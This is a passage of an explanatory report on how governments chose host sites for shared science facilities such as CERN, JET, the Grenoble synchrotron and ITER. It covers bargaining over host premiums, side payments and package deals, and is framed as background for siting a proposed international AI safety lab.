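# How host sites were chosen for large international science facilities, and what this suggests for an AI safety lab

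## What a site contest decides and how candidates bargain

A site contest is a competition among governments to host a laboratory they will pay for together. European states held one in 1952 for CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. Later contests were over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France; the European Spallation Source, a neutron laboratory in Sweden; and the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope with sites in South Africa and Australia. The candidates usually also have to agree on who pays the largest share, whose firms get the contracts, and what the losing candidates receive for conceding.

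The *host* is the state, or group of states, where a jointly funded facility is located. A *non-host member* helps pay for and run the facility but does not house it. An *international AI safety lab*, a proposed research centre that several states would fund to study how to make advanced AI safe, would also have a host and non-host members. No group of governments has yet held a contest to host such a lab, so the closest precedents are the contests over physics and astronomy facilities.

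### Why states share a facility, and why each would rather host it

States share large science facilities mainly because of the cost. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), which draws on surveys of facility managers and public funders, reports that new facilities routinely cost billions of euros to build, and that operating costs then continue for decades. Many of the funders said they were close to the limit of what they could support. The next large telescopes, accelerators and light sources will cost more than any one country is likely to pay unless it sees a direct economic or security interest in them, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*.

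*International subscriptions*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, lists several benefits of membership, including access to instruments that no country could develop alone, a say in leading international research, and a reputation that attracts money and talent. Member countries get all of these whether or not they host the facility.

The host expects extra benefits. Hallonsten (2012), in *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration*, lists the usual hopes as high-tech firms settling around the site, a well-educated and well-paid workforce moving in, and prestige. Local scientists gain a leading facility nearby, while governments elsewhere may move research money away from their own scientists to pay for it. Politicians tend to talk about jobs. *Fusion site expected to go to France* (2005), a press report from the last days of the ITER contest, put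 the number at up to 10,000.

Some spending reaches the host almost automatically, because a laboratory buys services and hires support staff locally. The cluster of new firms is much less certain, and researchers dispute whether anyone can show that such facilities produce one. Hosting can even hurt a nearby laboratory. ESFRI, the forum in which European governments coordinate plans for research facilities, reviewed past contests in *How to identify, to compare and to choose the best sites* (2009). It found that the French fusion laboratory at Cadarache had lost money and people because of ITER, and that the British laboratory at Culham had shrunk beside an earlier European fusion machine.

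### What a host pays and what it risks

The other members expect a *host premium* in return for these advantages, meaning the extra share of the cost that a host pays above what it would pay as an ordinary member. The OECD gives hosts' total shares, of which the premium is only a part, as 58% for the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Hamburg, 45% for ITER and 55% for the three hosts of the Square Kilometre Array. Calculating the premium requires knowing what the host would otherwise have paid. This is fairly easy at CERN, where a formula sets contributions according to national income, but it is guesswork where members negotiate every share. The premium can also shrink after construction. Sweden and Denmark covered nearly half the cost of building the European Spallation Source but only 15% of the cost of operating it.

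Hosts end up paying large shares of the cost partly because other members have little reason to pay more than the minimum. At the XFEL, a country could join for 1% of the construction cost, about €11 million. Its scientists would then compete for machine time on the merit of their proposals, whatever their government had paid. The project's director, Massimo Altarelli, told Hallonsten that this drove countries to join at the lowest level they could. In June 2007, Germany decided to go ahead with construction although only 75% of the cost was covered.

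The cost estimate may also be wrong. The European Commission's *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010) reports that late changes to a design, after governments have approved it, have been the main cause of higher costs and delays. The host bears much of that risk, especially if it has promised to pay a percentage of the cost. Science's *Compromise Deal Hinges on a Graceful Runner-Up* (2004) reports that in early 2004 Europe and Japan each offered to pay 48% of ITER's $5 billion budget if they won the site. That share was $2.4 billion, and would have risen to $4.8 billion if the cost had doubled.

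A host without partners bears the whole cost. The United States chose a site in Texas for its Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, before it asked other countries to join. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the estimated cost then rose from $4.4 billion to $11 billion, and the government stopped the project after spending $2 billion. Barry Barish, a physicist at Caltech, blamed the failure partly on the late search for partners, in Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004). The XFEL had a milder form of this problem, as its managers found foreign governments harder to recruit because everyone knew the machine would be in Hamburg. An open contest is slow and causes quarrels, but it gives several governments a reason to take an interest.

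Competition can also push the winning offer above what the facility is worth, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Suppose that a laboratory would bring any host benefits worth €500 million, but nobody knows this. Three candidates' experts estimate the benefits at €350 million, €500 million and €650 million. If each candidate offers nearly as much as its own estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins the site and overpays. This can happen even if its experts were careful, because the most optimistic forecast leads to the highest bid. A prudent candidate therefore bids below its own estimate, and further below when it has many rivals.

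The winner's curse is strongest for benefits and costs that would be much the same anywhere, such as the final construction bill. It matters less when the site is worth more to one state than to the others, perhaps because that state already has the right scientists. A government that knowingly overpays for prestige is not suffering from the winner's curse, which comes from misjudging what the site is worth.

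### Contracts for everyone else

Non-host members want some of the work, and they commonly get it in two ways. An *in-kind contribution* is equipment or work that a member supplies instead of cash, which lets a government spend most of its contribution with its own firms and institutes. *Fair return* (in French, *juste retour*) is the rule or expectation that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays.

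The financial rules of the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray laboratory in Grenoble, include a fair return policy. Its buyers look for bidders in countries that have received too little work and give them the contract if they can match the lowest bid. By the time Hallonsten wrote, this practice conflicted with European Union competition law, and the newer projects in Hamburg and Lund relied on in-kind contributions instead. Fair return is still used elsewhere. For example, the Square Kilometre Array guaranteed its large members contracts worth at least 70% of their contributions.

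Both arrangements make it easier for members to accept a site abroad, but they also make the facility harder to build. ITER's members supply 80–90% of their contributions in kind, so parts from different continents have to fit together, and one late delivery can hold up the rest. Planners at the European Spallation Source once expected about half of the investment to come in kind, but its managers later told the OECD that 35% was just about manageable. The European Commission's experts warned that the wish for industrial returns can lead to worse technical choices and extra joints between components, which add cost and delay. Some of the cost of keeping non-host members content is therefore part of the price of the machine and never appears as a payment to anyone.

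### Experts, votes and the power to delay

Most contests begin with a *technical assessment*, in which experts compare candidate sites on stated criteria before or alongside the political decision. The criteria may include earthquake risk, power supply, transport, nuclear licensing, housing, schools, and jobs for the partners of staff. A candidate can strengthen its case by building a *precursor*, a smaller facility at its proposed site, before the decision. A working instrument is better evidence than promotional material, and it shows that the government is prepared to spend.

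Experts seldom decide which site is chosen, because several usually pass their assessment. Burton Richter, a former director of the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, told Physics Today that physicists ought to say which sites are acceptable and politicians should pick among those. ESFRI came to a similar view, and thought an assessment useful even without a ranking. Such an assessment rules out unworkable sites and gives ministers an agreed set of facts.

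The next stage depends heavily on the voting rule. The OECD's Global Science Forum, which helps governments set up joint research bodies, uses a fairly quick procedure. Interested states agree on a list of requirements, candidates submit bids, a small committee of neutral experts makes a recommendation, and the states then decide, usually by majority vote. Contests under the forum placed a biodiversity database in Copenhagen and an earthquake-risk project in Pavia. These projects were cheap, however. The funding listed for the Pavia project was about €25 million, some of it still awaiting approval.

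Governments that are about to spend billions generally want a veto, and sometimes they get one through the voting threshold. When Russia joined the XFEL with 23.1% of the shares, the partners changed the rules so that certain decisions needed at least 77% of the capital. The other members together held 76.9%, so they could not pass those decisions without Russia.

Under a consensus rule every member has a veto, including the candidate about to lose. That candidate can block construction by withholding its agreement, even if it persuades nobody that its site is better. Meanwhile the favourite's design team waits, prices rise, and a scientific field may go without the machine it needs. At some point the favourite does better by offering the other side something in return for its consent than by continuing to wait. A majority vote weakens this power without removing it, because an outvoted state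 can still leave and withdraw its money.

A *side payment* is money, contracts, posts or another facility given to a rival or an undecided member in return for accepting a site. In a *package deal*, the parties settle two or more facilities or offices together so that each side wins something. They can also divide one facility between two hosts, which is a *dual-site decision*. ESFRI advised negotiators to discuss compensation from the beginning, since it becomes much harder to arrange once a country feels that it has lost.

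Candidates can hold out longer when delay hurts them less. The party that minds delay less also tends to get better terms, as Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. Each side has reason to overstate the minimum it would accept, so enduring a harmful delay can be more convincing than making claims. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because they will live with its terms for longer. A laboratory may run for forty years, so each candidate may think a few years of deadlock worthwhile, even though the delay is wasteful for both.

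### A worked example

In this invented example, states A and B both want a laboratory. Membership is worth €200 million to each of them, wherever the laboratory is built. Hosting is worth a further €600 million to A and €400 million to B. If they fail to agree, nobody builds the laboratory and both states get nothing.

If A hosts the laboratory, A's benefits are 800 and B's are 200, for a total of 1,000. If B hosts, the total is only 800. Both can therefore do better with the laboratory in A, provided that A compensates B. To split the 1,000 equally, A pays B 300, which leaves each with 500.

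Now suppose A could build the laboratory alone, at an extra cost of 300. A's *fallback*, meaning what a party would be left with if the negotiation failed, rises from 0 to 800 − 300 = 500. B's is still 0. An agreement is worth 1,000, but A could have 500 of that without B, so they are bargaining over the other 500, and each gets half. A ends with 750 and B with 250. Since B already has 200 from membership, the side payment drops from 300 to 50.

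The general rule is that each side gets its fallback plus half the joint gain:

A's result = A's fallback + ½ × (total value − A's fallback − B's fallback)

B's result follows in the same way. In this example, each extra million in the value of A's fallback reduces the side payment A makes by half a million, and each extra million in the value of B's fallback increases it by the same amount. The last row of the table assumes that B could also build alone at an extra cost of 300, which would leave it with 600 − 300 = 300.

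| Who can build alone | A's fallback | B's fallback | Joint gain | A ends with | B ends with | A pays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| A only | 500 | 0 | 500 | 750 | 250 | 50 |
| Both | 500 | 300 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) notes two derivations of an equal split. The mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 from a few conditions that a fair solution should meet, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached it in 1982 from a model of alternating offers. The equal split assumes that the two parties are well matched. A party that was more impatient, or more afraid of talks breaking down, would get less than half.

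Muthoo subtracts the fallbacks first in a case where talks may collapse for reasons that neither side controls. If A gets its 500 only by choosing to walk out, bargaining theorists apply a stricter test, the outside option principle. Under this principle, a threat counts only if carrying it out would beat the deal that A would get anyway. That deal already gives A 500, so B could ignore the threat, and the side payment would stay at 300 unless A found a way to build alone for less than 300 extra. A threat to go ahead alone, such as Europe's threat to build ITER without Japan, is therefore most effective when the other side believes that the talks might fail.

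Real contests also involve things that the example leaves out, such as prestige. Governments cannot split the honour of hosting, and no sum of money fully replaces it. ESFRI observed that losers never forget, and that emotions play a key part once heads of government are involved.

Domestic politics can also strengthen a candidate's bargaining position. A minister who has promised voters the laboratory will find it hard to back down, and the other side knows this. When ministers on both sides have made such promises, Muthoo's account predicts long delay or no agreement.

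The example also has only two parties, but most contests include members that have a vote and no site of their own. In 2004 the six ITER partners were split three against three, and any of the four that were not bidding could have tipped the balance by switching sides. Theorists have no standard model of offers and counter-offers among more than two parties. Still, an uncommitted member may ask both candidates for contracts or posts in return for its support, and whatever it obtains reduces the gains left for A and B to divide.

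## European laboratories from 1952 to 1984

### CERN in 1952

In May 1952 the council planning CERN gave governments until the end of July to offer a site, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Denmark proposed Copenhagen, France Longjumeau near Paris, the Netherlands Arnhem, and Switzerland Geneva. Kowarski (1961) describes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* how his own planning group carried out the technical assessment. The group sent the same questionnaire to the local authorities at all four sites and compared their answers.

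After a day of presentations in Amsterdam that October, delegates agreed that any of the four sites would do. *CERN* (2024), by the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef, summarises the official history of the argument that followed. Niels Bohr, the senior figure in European physics, wanted the laboratory in Copenhagen. Other delegations thought the city too cold, too remote and too closely tied to Bohr, and the British worried that it was close to Russia. Denmark withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became a European centre for theoretical physics. France withdrew mainly because many members preferred a smaller, less dominant host.

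That left Geneva and Arnhem. Italy and France backed Geneva, while Britain, Germany and the northern countries preferred Arnhem. CERN's *Where to build?* credits Geneva's success to its central location, Swiss neutrality, and the international organisations already in the city. But thirty years later the Dutch delegate, Jan Hendrik Bannier, recalled that the French would have walked out if the fight had gone on, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project. The Netherlands withdrew its bid, and the minutes record a unanimous decision.

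The concession to Denmark was temporary. Kowarski reports that theoretical work was to stay in Copenhagen only until Geneva had its essential buildings and first equipment, which the council expected to take three years. According to Genève internationale's *CERN*, Switzerland set aside 30 hectares of land and promised 4.5 million of the 120 million Swiss francs needed, or just under 4%. The Netherlands, which had lost its bid to host, pledged 3.65%, so apart from the land, Switzerland paid almost no premium for hosting.

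Switzerland still had to win over voters in Geneva. The communist Workers' Party collected enough signatures for a referendum on banning the laboratory from the canton, and other opponents feared for Swiss neutrality. A ban would have made the agreement reached in Amsterdam nearly useless, but voters rejected the ban by 16,528 to 7,332 in June 1953.

### CERN's second laboratory

In the 1960s Europe's particle physicists wanted an accelerator with more than ten times the energy of CERN's largest machine. Pestre (1992), in *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s*, traces the dispute over where to put it. Almost everyone assumed the accelerator needed a new site, and the proposed laboratory became known as CERN II. The planners had in mind a ring 2.4 kilometres across, built on the surface, and the land at Geneva was too narrow and too heavily populated for this. They also thought it fair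 for another region to benefit.

CERN invited site offers in June 1964, and within a year nine member states had made 22. Governments wanted the usual benefits of hosting, and offering a site committed them to very little. As late as December 1968, some candidate states had still not said whether they would help pay for the machine.

CERN's leaders planned to choose the site last, so that no government could refuse to join because its site had lost. They also tried to make the technical assessment as neutral as possible. Early comments by CERN's staff had angered the countries whose sites they described unfavourably, Britain in particular. The council therefore appointed a panel of three respected figures from countries that had not offered a site. One was Bannier, who had represented the Netherlands when it gave up Arnhem.

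The panel scored each site on how easily CERN could build there, how well the laboratory would operate, and how willing people would be to move there with their families. In its December 1967 report, no site got the best mark in all three categories. The French and Italian sites each got the best mark in two, and the Greek site came last in all three. CERN's council thanked the panel and noted the report without discussing it.

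Every candidate government except France, whose site had done best overall, then sent in criticisms. Belgium objected that adding together scores for hard ground, climate and housing involved a good deal of personal judgement. Austria complained that the panel had ignored improvements Austria could make before the laboratory opened. The panel's neutrality did not help much, because the governments had never agreed how much each criterion should count, and any government that disliked its score could therefore reject the method.

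Hallonsten writes that Germany and Britain both threatened to leave unless they got the laboratory. Germany clearly did so in December 1969, when its cabinet agreed to join the project but announced that it would reconsider if the other members did not choose its site at Drensteinfurt. CERN's *Archives of Cornelius Jacobus Zilverschoon (1923-2012)* lists the other sites still in contention as Göpfritz in Austria, Focant in Belgium, Le Luc in France and Doberdo in Italy. Ministers from the six participating countries were due to meet in late January 1970 to choose a site. Days beforehand, Germany asked to postpone the meeting, and Switzerland, the organiser, cancelled it. Pestre thinks the German government had realised Drensteinfurt would not win.

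Britain's motives are less certain. It refused to join in June 1968, and Pestre attributes this to money and politics. The British economy was in difficulty, and President de Gaulle had recently vetoed the country's entry into the Common Market. On this account, the site was not the reason. The refusal was still expensive for the other countries, because Britain paid about a quarter of CERN's budget. The planners cut the programme from 1,776 million Swiss francs to 1,335 million.

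Neither country had a veto. CERN's rules allowed members to start a programme without those that did not want it, and the revised rules required only a two-thirds majority for the budget. Germany could still stop the project because the remaining participants could not easily replace its money, especially with Britain already gone.

In February 1970, John Adams, the project's director, proposed solving the siting problem by building the accelerator beside the existing laboratory in Geneva. Over the next few months, he and his colleagues worked out how to fit it there. They planned to put the ring in a tunnel about 30 metres underground and use CERN's older accelerator to feed particles into it. According to CERN's archive, the cost was 1,150 million francs, against 1,480 million for a new site, and the construction time was six years instead of eight.

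The council finally approved a ring 2.2 kilometres across, only slightly smaller than the one that was supposedly too big for Geneva. Colin Ramm, who headed a CERN division, had argued for building there since 1961 but had almost no support. The years of rivalry therefore resulted partly from an assumption that CERN had never examined closely.

Adams's plan settled the site dispute because no government had to pay for a new laboratory in a rival's territory. It also saved money and helped bring back Britain, which joined under a new government in December 1970. CERN's council completed its approval in February 1971, although Denmark and Greece stayed out. Not all the candidates welcomed the change, and Italy in particular regretted that CERN had dropped the earlier plan without discussion. But by then an American rival near Chicago was well ahead, and further delay would have hurt everyone.

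### The Joint European Torus

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a fusion experiment that the European Community planned in the 1970s. It used a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine very hot gas. Europhysics News (1975) reports that a design team of about 25 people had started work at Culham, near Oxford, in September 1973. The planners hoped to have a site and formal approval during 1975.

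Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community's ministers had agreed on 15 December 1975 that JET was worth building, but that the European Commission had not proposed a site by then (Hansard, 1976). Ministers again failed to agree in February 1976. The Commission then proposed Ispra, its research centre in northern Italy. In a parliamentary debate that November, the British government rejected Ispra because the centre had no relevant experience (Hansard, 1976). Europhysics News (1977) lists Culham, Cadarache in southern France and Garching near Munich among the other sites considered.

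Ministers were seeking a consensus on the site for JET. The Commission proposed that if they had not agreed by the end of 1976, it would choose the site itself, on the recommendation of a JET council voting by a two-thirds majority. The deadline passed, but ministers did not hand over the decision.

On 29 March 1977 they narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching. The energy minister Alex Eadie explained in Hansard (1977) why they went no further. Some governments had rejected the proposed organisation of JET, and there was a view that ministers had to settle who would run it before choosing a site, which gave them another reason to delay.

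By June an MP was asking who would pay the design team after the end of the month (Hansard, 1977). In the House of Lords, the Earl of Lauderdale mentioned complaints from Brussels that Britain had overplayed its hand and irritated smaller countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands (Hansard, 1977). That exchange took place just before a London summit at which the prime minister planned to raise JET, but the summit did not produce a decision either. The Community announced Britain's victory in the European Community Information Service's *Culham is site for European Community JET* (1977), dated 27 October, more than 22 months after ministers had agreed that the machine was worth building.

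Britain's main argument was that Culham had a good record of building and running fusion machines and had concentrated on tokamaks since 1970. The design team was also based at Culham, so choosing it avoided moving the people who knew the project best. ESFRI later concluded that a strong international team, formed early, can make one site more appealing than the others.

These advantages explain Culham's lead over Ispra better than its victory over Garching, which also had an established fusion laboratory. The British government made its statements while promoting its own site, and all of them date from before October. They are good evidence of the deadlock, but not of why the other governments finally accepted Culham. The threat to the design team probably mattered, since a longer delay could have left the winner without a team to build the machine.

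### The synchrotron and the wind tunnel

The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility uses a circular accelerator to produce X-rays, mainly for studying materials and biological molecules. The European Science Foundation, an association of national research councils, promoted the project in the late 1970s but had no money to build it. In September 1980 the foundation invited proposals for a site. The European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures lists six proposals from the next two years: Risø in Denmark, Daresbury in England, Trieste in Italy, Strasbourg in France, and Dortmund and Hamburg in Germany. Engineers also studied a tunnel at CERN as a possible site, but the foundation rejected it.

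Discussion moved in 1981 to an intergovernmental committee, which also could not choose a site. Meanwhile, Strasbourg gained some sympathy in Germany because it was close to the German border. Grenoble, in the French Alps, entered the contest in 1982 after the director of a neutron laboratory there suggested it. Its supporters won over President Mitterrand, and France switched its bid from Strasbourg to Grenoble.

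On 26 October 1984 France and Germany announced that they would build the synchrotron in Grenoble and invited other countries to join. Hallonsten says the two countries offered to pay between 50 and 70% of the construction cost, and ESFRI gives the figure as 68%.

The announcement was part of a package deal that also placed the European Transonic Wind Tunnel, a facility for testing aircraft designs, in Cologne. Both countries had wanted the wind tunnel too, and Hallonsten reports an argument that it was a bigger prize than the synchrotron. The deal gave each government a new facility to show its voters. Two decades later, Europe and Japan used a larger package deal to settle the ITER site.

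The agreement ended the contest without a ranking of the sites. ESFRI found that a list of site criteria had been neither necessary nor relevant to the outcome. Grenoble won because two large states had promised most of the money. If the others refused to join, the two planned to pay the remaining third or so of the cost themselves or build something smaller. The other candidates had no comparable coalition, so they could either accept Grenoble or stay out.

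Several governments felt that France and Germany had overridden them. They gradually accepted the site, and in 1985 Italy, Spain and Britain signed a preliminary agreement with the two sponsors. Britain could no longer influence the location but still controlled its own contribution, and it offered only 7% of the construction and operating costs, although its many synchrotron scientists were likely to use the facility heavily. After hard negotiations it raised this to 14%, which the other partners still thought too low. France and Germany had saved time by settling the site between themselves, but they then needed money from countries they had left out of the decision. The members signed the final convention in December 1988, more than four years after the announcement.

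### From the common good to national interest

Hallonsten sees a shift in how European governments behaved in such negotiations. In 1952, he argues, they put the common good first and looked for a site that everyone could accept. By the time of CERN II they were openly putting their own interests first, and he finds the same attitude in later projects. He is cautious about the reasons, noting that CERN was fairly cheap and did not compete with national laboratories, and that accounts of the post-war years tend to be romantic. He concludes that there are few or no clear trends.

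The candidates in 1952 were less selfless than this contrast suggests. Denmark asked for something in return for withdrawing, and the Dutch gave way partly because they expected France to walk out. Still, three candidates conceded within a four-day meeting, which didn't happen in any of the later contests. They were also competing for a much smaller project. CERN's first seven-year budget was 120 million Swiss francs, while the original plan for CERN II would have cost almost fifteen times as much, not adjusted for inflation.

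Pestre's history suggests another explanation: different people were negotiating. For most of CERN's first fifteen years, a small group of founders, including Bannier, held the important seats on its council. Although they were supposed to represent their governments at CERN, they often spoke for CERN to their governments. From about 1967 national administrations took more control, especially in Germany, where industrialists and officials sat on the committee that advised the government and particle physicists were a minority. Budgets were also tighter. Governments may have cared about their own advantage all along but had less control over their delegates in 1952.

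JET fits Hallonsten's account fairly well, since Britain pressed for Culham hard enough to annoy its partners. The synchrotron fits only in part. France and Germany openly pursued their own interests in 1984, but they reached an agreement, whereas Germany's insistence on Drensteinfurt had stopped CERN II in 1970. Only one laboratory had been on offer in 1970, while in 1984 Germany could let France have the synchrotron because it was getting the wind tunnel.

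## How ITER reached a deadlock between two sites, 2001 to 2003

ITER is a much larger tokamak than JET, designed to release far more power from fusion than it takes to heat the gas inside. *French or Japanese Fusion?* (Lyne 2004) gives the target as 500 megawatts for at least 500 seconds. In 2003 the planners expected construction to cost about $5 billion and take ten years, followed by twenty years of experiments.

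ITER grew out of talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Its first members were the European Union, Japan, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and the United States. The United States left in the late 1990s after a study put the cost at $10 billion, and the others continued with a design that would cost about half as much. Canada helped with the design and then joined the negotiations over construction. In 2003 the United States returned, and China and South Korea joined. According to ESFRI, every member had to contribute at least 10%.

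The members agreed on their site requirements in January 2000, before any government had offered a site. That order should have made the contest easier to settle.

### The four candidates

Canada made the first offer in June 2001, for a site at Clarington, on Lake Ontario. The idea came from a group of industrialists and academics. Jean Jacquinot, a French fusion scientist who took part in the negotiations, recalls in ITER's *28 June 2005* that the offer made the project more credible because it connected ITER with a real place for the first time. It also spurred the other candidates to act. *Fifth ITER Negotiations Meeting* (Stewart, 2002) lists three more offers, all dated 5 June 2002. Japan proposed the village of Rokkasho, and the European Union proposed both Cadarache in France and Vandellòs in Spain.

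In Japan, Ohtake, Yamaguchi and colleagues report in *Rokkasho*, a government committee assessed three places, Naka, Rokkasho and Tomakomai, from mid-2001. Naka was the country's main fusion centre. The government originally intended to propose two sites. But a group of ruling-party lawmakers who promoted fusion pressed it to choose one, according to The Japan Times' *Rokkasho is fusion reactor candidate* (2002). The group's head, former prime minister Yoshiro Mori, agreed on Rokkasho with the prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi. The national science council, which Koizumi chaired, deferred to the two men, and the cabinet approved the choice on 31 May 2002. Japan had a single candidate almost eighteen months before Europe did.

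### The joint assessment of 2002

The technical assessment took place between September and December 2002. Canada, the European Union, Japan and Russia each sent four members, and the ITER project sent three. They spent about four days at each site. Their criteria covered technical matters, living conditions, licensing, finance, and relations between ITER and the host country. Canada brought more than 100 experts to make its case at Clarington.

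The assessors concluded in their final report, reproduced in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *サイト共同評価報告書について* ("On the joint site assessment report"), that all four sites met every requirement and that ITER could succeed at any of them. The table gives the main differences they described between the sites. Tritium, in the first row, is a radioactive form of hydrogen that ITER will use as fuel.

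| Site | Neighbouring facility | Main strengths | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarington | Nuclear power station | No earthquakes; tritium available next door; close to Toronto | No federal money; dock open to ocean-going ships nine months a year |
| Cadarache | Nuclear research centre with its own tokamak | Expert support from the start of construction | About 100 km by road from the dock; largest coils need on-site manufacture |
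| Rokkasho | Nuclear fuel plant | Large dock with a road to the site; good ground | Costly electricity; heavy snow; little housing; long journeys through Tokyo |
| Vandellòs | Two nuclear power plants, one closed | Dock 2 km away; very favourable weather | Railway line across the site; Spain's main fusion laboratory in Madrid |

A candidate could meet a requirement by promising to fix a problem, so a serious candidate was unlikely to fail. For instance, France promised to strengthen the roads to Cadarache, and the local government around Rokkasho outlined plans for new housing and an international school.

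As at CERN in the 1960s, the members had no agreed way to weigh different advantages against each other, such as a short road from the sea and a good laboratory next door. Even with one, they would have struggled to agree on a ranking, because three of the four parties doing the assessment had their own candidate sites. The assessors left the comparison of operating costs to the negotiators.

The assessment ensured that ITER would get a suitable site, but it gave no government that had offered one a reason to withdraw. Ned Sauthoff, the American planning officer for ITER, told Physics Today that the members were blessed to have one suitable site and "cursed by having more than one". Politicians therefore had to choose the site, as Burton Richter later said they should.

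### Europe chooses between France and Spain

The European Commission thought Europe would have a better chance of hosting ITER with a single candidate. In May 2003 research ministers agreed on a procedure for choosing one, despite Spain's resistance, as Agence Europe's *Council to decide on single ITER application by end September* (2003) reported. The Commission then appointed a group of seven, none from France or Spain, under David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser.

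The European Commission's *ITER Site Analysis Group Report* (2003) found no significant difference between Cadarache, in France, and Vandellòs, in Spain, in geology, transport, industry, licensing or local support. Cadarache's advantage was its existing staff and laboratories, which would reduce the risk of delays and extra costs during construction. Vandellòs was cheaper, but estimates of the saving varied widely. For the construction costs that the host alone would pay, a study for the French government put the saving at €34 million, one for the Spanish government at €274 million, and two for Europe's fusion programme at €127–152 million.

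The national studies differed so widely because they made different assumptions about suppliers. The French consultants used prices from recent large projects in France that had been open to international bidding. The Spanish government's consultants assumed that local suppliers would provide all the materials and labour for construction. King's group thought both figures were probably wrong.

The two governments also planned to pay in different ways. Spain promised new money and would keep its own fusion programme. France would draw its share from existing research budgets and from its regions, and would close Tore Supra, the tokamak at Cadarache. The group concluded in September that "either site would be likely to win" the international contest. Ministers had asked for help in choosing, but this was the second expert report to approve every site it assessed.

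Politicians took over the contest between the French and Spanish bids. Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar, asked France to drop its bid, according to Modern Power Systems' *The fusion race is on*. France refused, and won the support of the British prime minister, Tony Blair. Spain then doubled its offer from €450 million to €900 million at the last minute, according to Physics World's *EU backs France as ITER site*. Physics Today's *Europe Wrestles With ITER Site Bid* (2003) mentioned that Spain might give way in return for a neutron source or a high-speed railway line.

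According to ESFRI, the ministers' decision had to be unanimous. But Agence Europe (2003) reported that the French research minister said shortly before the meeting that a majority vote was possible, so Spain could not be sure that holding out would work. Both countries also faced an outside deadline, since the ITER members hoped to choose a site before the end of the year. Robert Aymar, a former head of ITER, warned that the other members would see little reason to accept a European site if Europe could not settle on one.

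On 26 November 2003 the ministers unanimously agreed to choose Cadarache and to put the European agency for ITER in Spain. The agency, which later opened in Barcelona, would be responsible for Europe's in-kind contributions. Hansard's *Competitiveness Council* records a British minister telling Parliament that Spain would also have one of the two EU directors. The deal gave Spain a permanent office and some influence over the project, though much less than it had wanted. CORDIS's *Council reaches a unanimous decision on Europe's ITER candidate site* credits the Italian presidency and the Commission with avoiding a divisive vote.

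### Why Canada withdrew

Clarington had solid ground, no earthquakes, a large city nearby and an adjacent supply of tritium. Research Money's *Canada’s opportunity to host ITER project fades as feds fail to commit* described it as "widely acknowledged as the best" of the sites. The evidence for this is thin, because the joint assessment did not rank them. The Spanish government's consultants compared costs in all four countries and found Spain the cheapest, though they were not a neutral source.

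The Clarington bid's weakness was its funding. Iter Canada, the consortium behind it, planned to pay for the site and buildings with private loans and repay them by selling goods and services to ITER once it was running. The assessors noticed that the other members might eventually pay for things that a host normally covers. Clarington's natural advantages were supposed to be enough without federal money. In October 2003, a government speaker told the Canadian parliament that Ottawa had submitted the bid on the understanding that it would need no federal funding (openparliament.ca, 2003).

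That assumption failed in 2002, when Japan and the European Union backed their bids with large sums of public money. In December 2002 Canada told the other members that it would review its offer, and expected to have a new one by the end of March 2003. In May 2003 an American diplomat was still waiting for it. *Still No Details On Revised Canadian Iter Bid*, a cable published by Scoop, records a Canadian official's admission that the rivals were far ahead. Ontario promised to pay half of the $2.3 billion needed, but only if the federal government paid the rest.

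Canada's federal government had decided in 1995 that fusion research was not a priority. It now faced a bill of billions of dollars to host ITER, or about a billion to join without hosting. Canada's advantages could not make up for the missing money, because a good site could save the members some money but not enough to replace a host's contribution. Even by the Spanish side's figures, Vandellòs was only €516 million cheaper than Cadarache over the first ten years, while a host was expected to pay more than $2 billion towards construction.

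Canada announced on 23 December 2003 that it would neither host ITER nor join as a non-host member. Its letter to the other governments, printed in the IAEA's *ITER ITA Newsletter* (2003), cited "present priorities and other demands".

### The Reston meeting

By then the remaining members had met without Canada. In early December, delegations had announced in Vienna that they had found enough money to build ITER at either Cadarache or Rokkasho, which removed the last practical reason for ruling out either site. Ministers from the six members met on 20 December in Reston, Virginia, outside Washington, and many people expected a decision.

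China and Russia supported Cadarache, and the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho. Counting the two candidates' own votes, the split was three to three. Le Monde's *Decision on the choice of the site for ITER reactor deferred* (2003) cites a delegate who said South Korea had decided during the meeting to abstain, but later reports still listed it among Rokkasho's supporters.

The ministers said both sites were excellent and postponed the choice, probably until February. They gave themselves until the end of December to send the two candidates further questions. They also asked for a quick study of a "broader project approach to fusion power", which later became the basis for compensating the losing candidate.

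### The Iraq war and the American position

The split resembled the one over the American-led invasion of Iraq nine months earlier. France, Russia and China had opposed the war, while Japan and South Korea had supported the United States. Le Monde (2004) reported that some French leaders thought Washington wanted "to punish" France, and noted that Japan had agreed to send soldiers to Iraq. Critics quoted by New Scientist (2004) suspected the same, but also suggested that the United States wanted Japan's help with an expensive particle accelerator.

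American officials gave a technical reason for supporting Rokkasho, the Japanese site. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham told business leaders in Tokyo on 9 January 2004 that Rokkasho was "the superior site" because it was well placed to receive ITER's large components, according to FPN's *Abraham Endorses Japan as ITER Site* (2004). Raymond Orbach, another American official, gave much the same explanation in 2005, according to The Vindicator's *Site in southern France chosen for $13B nuclear fusion reactor*.

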